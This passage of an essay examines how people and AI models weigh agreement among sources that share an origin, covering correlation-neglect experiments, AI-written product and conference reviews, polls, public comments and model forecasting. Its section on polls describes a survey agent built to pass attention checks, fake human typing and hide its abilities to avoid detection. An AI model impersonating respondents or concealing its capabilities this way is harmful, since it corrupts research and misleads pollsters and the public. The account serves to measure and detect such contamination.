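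Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for using the reports correctly, to 1, for taking them all at face value. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Tripling the stakes barely changed the medians, which were then 0.65 and 0.02. A statistical model that sorted people into two types put about one in six close to the correct answer and the rest at an average of 0.79.

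In a simpler version of the task, the median score for overlapping reports fell to zero. A 2013 draft by Enke and Zimmermann attributed the neglect to people's limited understanding of statistics. The published version, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, concludes instead that most participants could do the calculation but approached the problem the wrong way when it was moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the original estimates greatly reduced the neglect. That is encouraging, but the participants had a diagram of who had reported what to whom, which readers of reviews lack.

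### Four articles, one expert

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used material closer to what people read online. In the first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert (a true consensus). A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert (a false consensus). A baseline group read one article on each side.

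Four more experiments, also with 240 people each, varied the material. The table shows how many points each kind of consensus added to the baseline group's rating.

| Material | True consensus | False consensus |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Economic news, after identifying the experts cited | 14 | 11 |
| Economic news, people who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
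| News about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Most participants could identify the experts they had read about, so forgetting doesn't explain the first result. In the fourth experiment, half of the participants had just said that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles that shared one. The gap between 20 and 14 points wasn't statistically significant, so Yousif and colleagues conclude that even these people fell for the illusion. But with only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest discount.

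Some of the readers who gave full weight to a false consensus may have been reasoning sensibly. If four journalists choose to quote the same economist, she may be the best one to ask; the journalists would then be like the meteorologist's discerning followers in the earlier discussion of dependent believers. Four economists may also have worked from the same government statistics, so citing all four would add less evidence than it seems to. Neither reason applies to the four articles that quote the same student who saw the bear. They plainly report one sighting, and people discounted the repeats almost completely.

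### One person, three times

Repetition can also distort estimates of how popular an opinion is. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments to read from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners on preserving open space. Each student read one supportive comment by a man called Jim, three by Jim, or three by different people, then estimated what share of the state's homeowners agreed. The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three by Jim and 72% after three by different people. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken.

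Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues report that one person repeating an opinion three times was on average 90% as influential as three people. That figure seems to be a ratio of the estimates themselves, since the estimate of 66 for repetition is about 91% of the 72 for three people. A single comment scores 79% on the same measure, so the 90% figure makes repetition look more powerful than it was. Relative to a single comment, Jim's two extra comments raised the estimate about 60% as much as two extra people did. For the opinion of the discussion group, the same calculation gives results from a third to more than 100%, depending on the study.

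Weaver and colleagues think that a repeated opinion feels familiar, and that people mistake familiarity for popularity. Two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, students read a party member's view either once or three times. When the party was an invented Belgian one, the repetition raised their estimate of support for the view from 43% to 63%. It had no effect when the party was the Republican Party, whose position they already knew. In the other, Princeton students who knew what their fellow students thought about opening professional schools also ignored the repetition at first, but it swayed them after they had spent five minutes reading an unrelated article. Repeated opinions may therefore sway a shopper who reads reviews at lunch and buys in the evening more than one who decides at once.

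### When people do discount

The bear experiment suggests that people can discount shared sources if the dependence is obvious. In other experiments, people also discounted majorities whose members all relied on one piece of hearsay, had all perceived the same event, or shared a motive for their claims. But they didn't discount a majority whose members had similar cognitive traits. This is worrying because agents that run on one model are more like people with the same habits of thought than like people passing on the same rumour.

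Explaining why independence matters also seems to help. *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (University of New South Wales, 2022) describes an experiment at the university in which the illusion of consensus shrank once people learned how the original sources had used evidence. But *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, a later paper by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, notes that people in that experiment favoured independent sources only when the researchers strongly stressed their independence.

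The later paper also shows that repeating one expert's opinion raises confidence only up to a point. Participants saw up to ten mock social media posts, from ten different news outlets, supporting a claim about genetically modified crops. In one group, each post cited a different expert, and in the other, every post cited the same expert. After four posts, confidence in the claim had risen by similar amounts in both groups. With further posts, it kept rising in the first group but levelled off in the second. A second experiment, with posts opposing the crops, had much the same result. Since Yousif and colleagues stopped at four articles, they may have measured the illusion at its strongest.

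These averages hide a minority who do most of the discounting. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts, and almost all of them moved towards the consensus. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to a consensus of independent sources. Results for cascades are also mixed. Richardson et al. (2025) suggest that people can become more vigilant by thinking about who spoke first and who had higher status, but the results of earlier experiments differ on how often they do.

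### When the advisers are AI

Experiments suggest that people treat agreement among AI advisers much as they treat agreement among people. For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then decided. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

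People were more accurate with a panel of three advisers than with one, but a panel of five helped no more than a panel of three. People relied too much on unanimous or nearly unanimous panels, including when the panels were wrong. A single dissenting adviser made people less inclined to conform, but wide disagreement confused them.

The advisers were all decision trees, which are simple sets of prediction rules, and for each task the researchers had trained them on the same 500 cases. A language model wrote up the reasons for every tree's advice. The participants saw separate AI advisers, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if they learned of the common origin. People don't always give AI panels too much credit, though. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite an experiment on social issues in which people seemed to regard AI as a mere tool and didn't take agreement among several agents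 as a sign of reliability.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether people judge a consensus differently when told that the agreeing agents share a model. The experiments with human sources suggest that labelling a set of kettle reviews "these reviewers all use the same model" would have little effect, because the label describes a shared way of thinking but leaves readers to work out why that matters. A warning that the reviewers would all make the same mistake about the kettle might have more effect.

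### When the reader is AI

Many people now ask an assistant to read the reviews for them, so the model has to discount repeated opinions. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether a model does this in a setting where the correct answer is known exactly. The model saw six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt listed which reports shared a source and gave the strength of the correlation between their errors.

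How confident the model should be depends heavily on that correlation. Suppose all six reports are "yes", and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the errors are independent, the model should assign yes a probability of 98%. If each source's three reports always agree, the six reports count as only two, and the probability should be 78%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discounted agreeing reports by almost exactly the right amount at every level of correlation, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did not. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they were equal to as evidence and how many Haiku counted them as.

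| Error correlation within a source | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku therefore counted three copies as nearly three separate reports. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, made a different mistake by staying too close to the starting probability regardless of the reports. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning off, while the two accurate models could reason briefly, so the difference in accuracy may come from the setting as much as from the models.

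The positive results show that leading models can discount repeated opinions correctly when they are given the correlation, but a page of reviews doesn't state it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Shao et al., 2026) found that models can also notice a clue about sources and fail to act on it. Similarly, people who said that separate sources were more believable hardly used that belief.

Models that share a source can also mislead other models. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of true fragments that suggested a false rumour. The group still accepted the rumour more than half of the time after a majority vote, and also after review by a judge model that could see the original material. The agents' explanations could differ from one another but rest on the same unverified connection.

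*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence. It also found that a model adopts another source's error more readily when it already found that error plausible. An assistant that runs on the same model as the reviewers is likely to find the same wrong answer plausible, so it is a poor choice for spotting their shared mistakes.

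### Too much suspicion

The opposite error is to discount agreement among independent sources. A reader who counts nine independent witnesses as one discards nearly all of their evidence.

Shao and colleagues produced this error deliberately by telling models to use only the earliest report from each source, a common remedy for double counting. When the six reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. For Haiku, the instruction increased error when the reports were independent by about as much as it reduced error when they were copies. Counting each source once is therefore useful only if reports that share a source also share their errors.

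People may make the same mistake when they suspect they are dealing with machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants judged whether each of several partners was a person or an AI agent, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's expression. They resisted partners they took for AI, though less so as they spent more time with agents. This resistance depended on what participants believed, so a person mistaken for a bot could also lose influence. Heavy repetition can have a similar effect. Connor Desai and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can cause distrust because it can look like an attempt to persuade.

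Some loss of trust is justified even when every review is honest. Suppose nine reviewers, each right 70% of the time, all recommend a kettle. If their opinions are independent, their agreement favours the kettle by about 2,050 to 1. A 1% chance that all nine reviews repeat one opinion reduces this to about 16 to 1, because copies are much more likely to agree than independent opinions. A 10% chance reduces it to 3.5 to 1.

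A reader who starts at even odds and puts the chance of copying at 10% when it is really 1% will therefore be 78% confident in the kettle instead of 94%. That reader is too suspicious, but even a 1% chance of copying removes most of the evidence's weight. So fake reviews can weaken honest ones even on pages without fakes, as long as readers can't tell which pages those are.

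## Reviews, surveys and public comments

Shoppers should be more or less suspicious of reviews depending partly on how many a model wrote. Researchers and detection companies have published estimates of the share of AI text in product reviews, scientific reviews and online surveys. The effect of a given share on the aggregate varies, because a star rating, a referee's score, a poll and a set of letters to a regulator are each supposed to show something different.

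### Product reviews

A star rating is supposed to summarise buyers' experiences of a product. In 2025 Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked reviews of best-selling products on Amazon and published the result as *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*. Pangram found the highest share in baby products (5.2%), compared with 1.7% in gardening. The overall share may well have risen since.

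AI-written reviews can hardly have moved the average ratings if they make up only 3% of the total. Of the reviews that Pangram attributed to AI, 74% gave five stars, compared with 56% of the rest. Mixing in 3% of such reviews raises the overall share of five-star reviews from 56% to about 56.5%. The gap suggests that some of the AI-written reviews are fake, but satisfied buyers may also have less to say and be more willing to use a model to write their reviews.

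TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert* reports that 93% of the suspected reviews carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label, so most of them probably came from people who had ordered the product. The label doesn't prove that a review is honest, because a seller can refund a buyer in exchange for praise.

If the purchase is invented, a shopper can learn nothing about the kettle from the stars or the text. If a real buyer picks four stars and asks an assistant for a paragraph to go with them, the stars are still based on one real kettle, and only the text is in doubt. Suppose 400 buyers do this, and the assistant tends to mention that a kettle boils quickly. Perhaps 300 reviews will praise its speed, although only a dozen buyers noticed it. The average rating is as reliable as before, but the praise for speed mostly reflects the assistant's tendency to mention it.

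AI help does less harm to a review's text if the buyer supplies the content. In a consumer survey by Bazaarvoice, which manages reviews for retailers, 83% of those who used outside AI tools said they wrote the full review themselves first, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Bazaarvoice Research Finds Consumers Are Using AI to Help Edit Reviews*. I'd treat that figure as an upper bound, because people may not like to admit they didn't, and Bazaarvoice's business depends on shoppers trusting reviews.

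Shoppers who read only a site's AI summary of the reviews also get a distorted picture. In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that these summaries pick out themes that recur across reviews, and that fake reviews produce more of these themes because their wording is similar. Suppose ten of a kettle's 100 reviews are fake and all praise the handle, while the other 90 are spread evenly over 30 other topics. The handle gets ten mentions and every other topic gets three. A summary would lead with the handle, though 90 of the reviews are about something else. Honest reviews written with the same AI assistant could have the same effect, because they may also resemble one another.

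### What the law on fake reviews reaches

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since 21 October 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews, among other practices. It has no requirements specific to AI, as the law firm Mintz (2024) pointed out, but it applies to AI-written reviews as it does to any others.

A business breaks the rule if it writes, creates or sells a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. A star rating without text counts as a review. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which explains the rule to companies suspected of breaking it, gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

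In answers to businesses' questions, FTC staff explain that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write. The rule covers misstated experiences but not misstated opinions, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who falsely claims to like a product. It also doesn't require sites that only host reviews to check whether they are genuine, even if the sites combine star ratings.

So the thousand kettle buyers who all use one assistant don't break the rule, and neither does the site that averages their ratings. The rule sets a standard for individual reviews, so it can't address correlation between them. Pangram's article considerably overstates the law by calling AI-generated reviews illegal.

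Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, and the first public cases followed in spring 2026 (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). The makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller, allegedly rewarded customers for five-star reviews and got employees to post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local repair businesses and gave them five-star reviews. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operators of a government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews. These are old kinds of fraud, and the first two cases, as described in published accounts, do not depend on AI.

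The FTC has become more lenient towards the tools themselves. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a review generator with no real legitimate use. Some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the generator. The commission cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, the same date as its warning letters. It reasoned that it shouldn't condemn a service merely because somebody could misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

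### Three referees, one model

Organisers of scientific conferences ask several scientists to review and score each submitted paper, because a single reviewer might miss a flaw or dislike the topic. The average score is supposed to summarise the conclusions of several experts who read the paper separately.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences, publishes all its reviews, so anyone can check them for AI-written text. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) used Pangram's detector to classify 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-written, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The conference had 75,800 reviews and 19,490 papers in total, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Emi works for Pangram and so has an interest in the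 result, but he also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-written.

That comes to about four reviews per paper. If the AI-written reviews were distributed at random, roughly a fifth of the papers received at least two of them, and about 600 received three or more.

Three reviews from one model are worth much less than three from different people. Suppose every referee, human or AI, has a 60% chance of missing a fatal flaw. Three human referees who err independently will all miss a given flaw about 22% of the time. Now suppose the model never detects half of all fatal flaws, perhaps because it accepts a certain kind of proof without checking it, and each of its reviews has an independent 80% chance of catching any other flaw. A single AI review still misses 60% of flaws, the same as a person. But three AI reviews, or even thirty,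 will all miss a given flaw about 50% of the time.

It gets worse if the authors used the same model before submitting, which Emi thinks most of them probably do. He draws the conclusion that an AI review will then be redundant, because the authors have seen its criticisms already. The effect on error-catching is larger than that suggests. If the authors ran the model once and fixed everything it found, five-sixths of the flaws left in the paper are ones it can't see. Three AI referees would catch only about 17% of the remaining flaws, while three human referees whose oversights had nothing to do with the model's would still catch 78%. (Human referees who trained in the same field have blind spots in common too, so 78% is generous.)

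Emi didn't measure whether AI-written reviews of a paper resemble each other more than human reviews of the same paper do. Researchers could make that comparison with the public data, and would learn more about the value of the reviews from it than from the number of reviews. They would need to compare the flaws the reviews identify, not their wording.

Emi found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review. He infers that reviewers let the model judge the paper as well as write the review, since rewording a human verdict shouldn't change the score. I'm less sure, because reviewers weren't assigned to use AI at random, and a reviewer in a hurry might both use a model and approve the paper without much scrutiny. Whatever the cause, averaging several such reviews doesn't remove the upward bias, so a paper's chances depend partly on how many of its reviewers used AI.

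ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for its output. Reviewers may use one to help with spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review may violate the conference's code of ethics. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, asks what the objection would be if the model's reviews were as good as a person's. One answer is that a conference can run the model once itself if it wants a model's review. It gains very little when three referees each run the model privately and submit the results as their own.

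### AI respondents in polls

Poll respondents must belong to the population being surveyed and give their own answers, and an AI agent that fills in the questionnaire meets neither requirement. Unlike referees, respondents don't need to have formed their opinions separately.

Westwood (2025) describes building such an agent in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. For each survey, the agent received a persona with traits such as age, education, income and state drawn from census proportions, and it remembered its earlier answers. It took a realistic amount of time to read each page and made realistic typos. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, a model long since superseded, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to weed out careless respondents and crude bots. It also hid its abilities by nearly always declining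 to try tasks that few people could manage, such as reciting the US Constitution.

A small number of agents like this can swing a close poll. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. So few are needed because a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people. Putting the false leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents. Averaging several polls helps only if most of them are free of fake respondents. In a simulated series of ten polls, fewer than 30 in each of five polls were enough to turn a narrow lead into an apparent tie.

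The margin of error gives no warning of this. For a share p among n respondents, pollsters usually calculate it as

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which assumes that every response is a separate random draw from the population. If a fraction f of the responses come from agents, and a share q of the agents choose the answer that a share p of real people choose, the expected error is

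$$\text{bias} = f\,(q-p)$$

The first quantity falls as responses come in, and the second rises with the agents' share of them. Suppose real opinion is evenly split, 1,500 people answer, and agents that favour one side 70% of the time join them. Ignoring the luck of the draw, the poll would report:

| Agents added | Reported support | Stated margin of error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | ±2.5 points | 0 |
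| 100 | 51.3% | ±2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 55.0% | ±2.2 points | 5 points |
| 1,500 | 60.0% | ±1.8 points | 10 points |

With 500 agents, the poll looks more precise, but its stated range no longer includes the true value. If the pollster stops at a fixed number of responses, the agents replace real people rather than adding to the sample, so the margin of error stays about the same while the bias grows. Weighting the sample by age or party doesn't necessarily help. When Westwood told the agent to favour one party, it still reported its assigned party affiliation and changed only its opinions.

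Someone who runs agents only to collect survey payments could also skew the results unintentionally, because a model's answers are biased even without instructions to favor one side. Without any political instruction, Westwood's agent named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time and preferred the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56% to 38%. None of its personas under 30 owned a home. Each answer is believable by itself, but a real sample includes some homeowners under 30.

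### How many respondents are machines

Westwood's critics replied that he had shown only what an agent could do, without evidence that agents were doing it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from a model, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that remain undetected in a survey company's panel. The third is much harder to achieve because the company also tracks devices and behaviour over many surveys, and Westwood had tested only the second. They also object that he withheld his code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply. Their distinction still seems correct to me.

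Better evidence arrived in October with *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The team put 12 detection tests into a survey and first gave it to 211 people in person to see which tests humans fail. They kept five, including tests for unnatural typing, responses to instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read, and answers that no ordinary person could give. Only 2.4% of the in-person participants failed any of the five, while all the commercial AI agents failed at least one when given only simple instructions.

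The share of respondents who failed the tests on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person group, to 41% in the Amazon Mechanical Turk sample. Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text, rather than machines. An agent that knew the tests in advance could evade all those it tried, but it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. That loss would probably deter people who use agents to make money, but a campaign trying to shift a poll's results might accept it.

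The suspect responses raised the Mechanical Turk average on a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. That average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, it fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group. The effect is presumably largest on a question like this one, which asks about the same practice that contaminated the sample.

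Online surveys had impostors before people used AI to answer them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and took the surveys for money. Such people can now use a language model to hide the poor English that used to give them away.

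### Open answers

It is probably more common for real participants to have a model answer the questions that require writing. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported doing this, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not catch it. The practice matters most to researchers who ask open questions to hear things they hadn't thought of. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) calls the danger homogenization, meaning that the answers become more alike.

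Researchers who look only at wording can easily miss how similar the reasons behind AI answers are. The answers Westwood's agent gave to the same political question scored only about 0.07 on a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 means identical. Yet in the examples he prints, all six Republican personas oppose climate regulation because of what it would cost businesses, workers or households, and all four Democratic personas support it. Personas with less education spell worse, but none gives an unexpected reason.

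Unexpected reasons may disappear in the same way when participants use an assistant. Somebody who opposes a climate rule because an inspector was once rude to them might type "against, write two sentences" and submit the assistant's remark about jobs. The count of supporters and opponents would still be right, but the count of reasons would reflect what the model typically writes, and a larger sample would only make that count look more reliable.

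### Twenty thousand emails

When a public body asks for comments on a proposed rule, officials can learn about consequences they had overlooked. The number of comments also gives them a rough idea of how many people care, though comments aren't votes. In June 2025, officials at Southern California's South Coast Air Quality Management District had to interpret the number of comments on a proposal to charge fees on gas heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones.

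The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items attract fewer than ten. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that public records later showed the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. His lobbying firm's clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

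The headline of Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* goes further than the evidence. Takemura reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers AI tools for personalising messages. Still, several messages under different names came from one CiviClick address, and one email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

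Staff contacted 172 of the supposed authors to ask whether they had sent the comments. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the share of comments sent without the person's knowledge could be from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, since someone who had never heard of the matter might be quicker to reply, or might delete the message as spam. The replies alone show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 comments were unauthorised. The agency correctly said that it couldn't reach a definite conclusion.

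Even if every comment was genuine, officials couldn't infer from them what most residents wanted. The 20,000 commenters were about one in 850 of the district's 17 million residents. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so about one in 25 of them wrote, and Klink said the company knew which local people would respond to the message. Officials could infer that somebody had paid for an effective campaign and, if the comments were real, that thousands of people were willing to put their names to it. A campaign of the same size for the other side would have been no better as evidence of what most residents wanted.

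Organisers have distributed form letters for decades without AI, and the repeated wording is a clue that the letters share a source. CiviClick advertises tools for writing custom letters instead. If a model rewords each letter, officials lose that clue and may mistake one set of talking points for the separate reasoning of thousands of people.

It is also unclear how much the emails mattered. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that they almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink made the same claim, though consultants have an incentive to say their work was effective. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

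A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who denied sending comments that regulators had received under their names. The comments opposed air-quality rules and were emailed through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) identifies the group behind the emails as the Common Sense Coalition. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that by October, regulators had recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the group had claimed victory.

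### People who need the help

Officials shouldn't ignore a comment just because a model wrote it. A tenant in Los Angeles who works two jobs, speaks mainly Spanish and has just learned that her next water heater may cost more would probably not comment without help. If she tells an assistant what she pays now and what she can afford, and it turns that into a clear letter in English, the agency gains a real opinion and a useful fact. Comment periods have always favoured people with free time and practice at writing to officials, so such help could make the comments more representative. Emi similarly accepts that in peer review a model can help reviewers whose native language isn't English to say what they mean.

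If a resident only clicked a button marked "oppose" and an AI agent wrote her letter, it might contain a paragraph about strain on the power grid, a problem she had never considered, that also appears in 5,000 other letters. Officials could fairly count her among the opponents, but they would have no reason to think that 5,000 people had worried about the grid.

Measures against AI text can easily shut people out. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, which hears appeals over failed requests for environmental information, stopped taking appeals by email in 2026 after receiving long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant references. Appellants now have to use a web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) describes internal messages in which one official wanted exceptions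 for people who aren't "tech savvy", another raised the office's duties under equality law, and a third pointed out that anyone could paste AI text into the form. The €50 fee for each appeal probably does more than the form to prevent a flood of submissions, but it is hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer to write their appeal.

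## Forecasts and prediction markets

Unlike a public comment, a forecast can be checked against what happens. Forecasting is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can measure how accurately a crowd of AI agents answers open questions, and how much each extra agent adds to that accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over N questions:

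$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone with a score above 0.25 would have done better by doing that.

The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) show in *Foresight Arena*. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, the honest forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. Forecasters who become overconfident because they mistake repeated opinions for independent ones will therefore score worse on average.

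### How a price pools what traders know

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance will buy below 70p and sell above it, so people read the price as a probability.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gives an example of how a price can combine facts known to different traders. A contract pays £1 if a company hits its profit target, which it will do if sales were strong in at least two of three countries. Each country had a 50% chance of strong sales, and each of three traders knows the result for one country. All three countries did well. The first trader knows that one country did well, so the chance that at least one of the other two did too is 75%, and he buys until the price is 75p. The second trader can infer the first one's good news from that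 price without being told. She combines it with her own and buys until the price is almost £1.

Now suppose all three traders had read the same report about the same country. The price should stop at 75p, even with 900 traders. But a trader who wrongly assumed that the first buyer had looked at a different country would push the price to £1, implying certainty about a claim that has a one-in-four chance of being false. A price can pool only the information traders have, and only if they interpret one another's trades correctly.

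### Twelve models, then fifteen

In an early test of crowds of models in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 models to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament and took the median forecast for each question. According to Douven, the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 human forecasters.

With 31 questions, though, a test can reliably detect only large differences. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 resolved questions to reliably detect an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over a market price. By the same arithmetic, 31 questions would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.07 or more.

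Douven's own study, published in July 2026, used 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold, a market where people bet play money. If a question's outcome became public before a model's training data ended, the model may repeat the answer from that data instead of forecasting it. Schoenegger's live questions avoided this problem, which is called leakage or contamination. To address it, Douven set aside 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025, too late for the outcomes to be in any model's training data.

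| Method, on the 94 clean questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Learned weighting (logistic regression) | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Learned weighting (small neural network) | 0.264 |
| Simple mean of the models | 0.313 |
| Median of the models | 0.343 |

The mean forecast of 15 models was considerably worse than no forecast. The Brier score of a mean forecast can't be worse than the average of the individual scores, so the models on average must have been at least as bad. They were often confident and wrong, and too often wrong in the same direction.

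The learned weighting did better because Douven fitted it to the outcomes of 160 earlier questions, which showed which models tended to be wrong when the others were right. The pooling rules that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried had no such record and never consistently beat a single answer. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of only −0.08 with its accuracy rank, but 0.48 with how distinctive its errors were. A forecaster with unusual but consistent errors can be more useful than a good one who repeats what most others predict. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

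This fits the theory well, but the evidence is thin. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance. The best weighting barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. It beat the simple mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage over the mean came from a minority of cases where the mean was badly wrong.

The trained method may have learned, in part, just to make cautious forecasts. Douven found that a formula using only two models did nearly as well, scoring 0.243. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast between 27% and 73%. Because it can't produce a confident forecast, the formula is safe to use on overconfident models. Douven also derived the formula from data that included about half of the test questions.

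### What leaked answers do to a track record

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that had resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of the later ones. Douven could make this comparison for ten other models, and all of them showed a gap in the same direction. On the 208 questions he collected first, many of them open to leakage, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher, and therefore worse, than that of the ten large commercial models. On the clean questions, it was 9% higher.

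Leakage also makes agreement among models look more trustworthy than it is. Models that all had access to reports of an outcome will all give the right answer, but no such reports exist for events that are still undecided. Someone who checked how often unanimous models were right about last year's events could conclude that unanimity is excellent evidence and rely on it to forecast next year's events.

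### Models against a market

Douven also compared the models with Manifold's traders. Since a closing price reflects news that no model had seen, he used the market price on the date each model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 0.347 and the price on its cut-off date scored 0.204, although 181 of the 208 questions were still open on that date.

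Douven argues that a crowd of models can match Schoenegger's human forecasters and still lose to Manifold's traders, which seems right. Schoenegger's humans were volunteers who each made a forecast at one point in time, much as the models did. Manifold's traders choose questions they know something about, bet repeatedly and react to one another. This difference doesn't explain why Douven's models did worse than 50%, but the test conditions may have contributed. Each model had to think briefly, answer from memory without web search and keep to a tight length limit. The study shows what a crowd of models could recall and guess, which is much less than a modern forecasting system can do.

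### Agents that do have separate information

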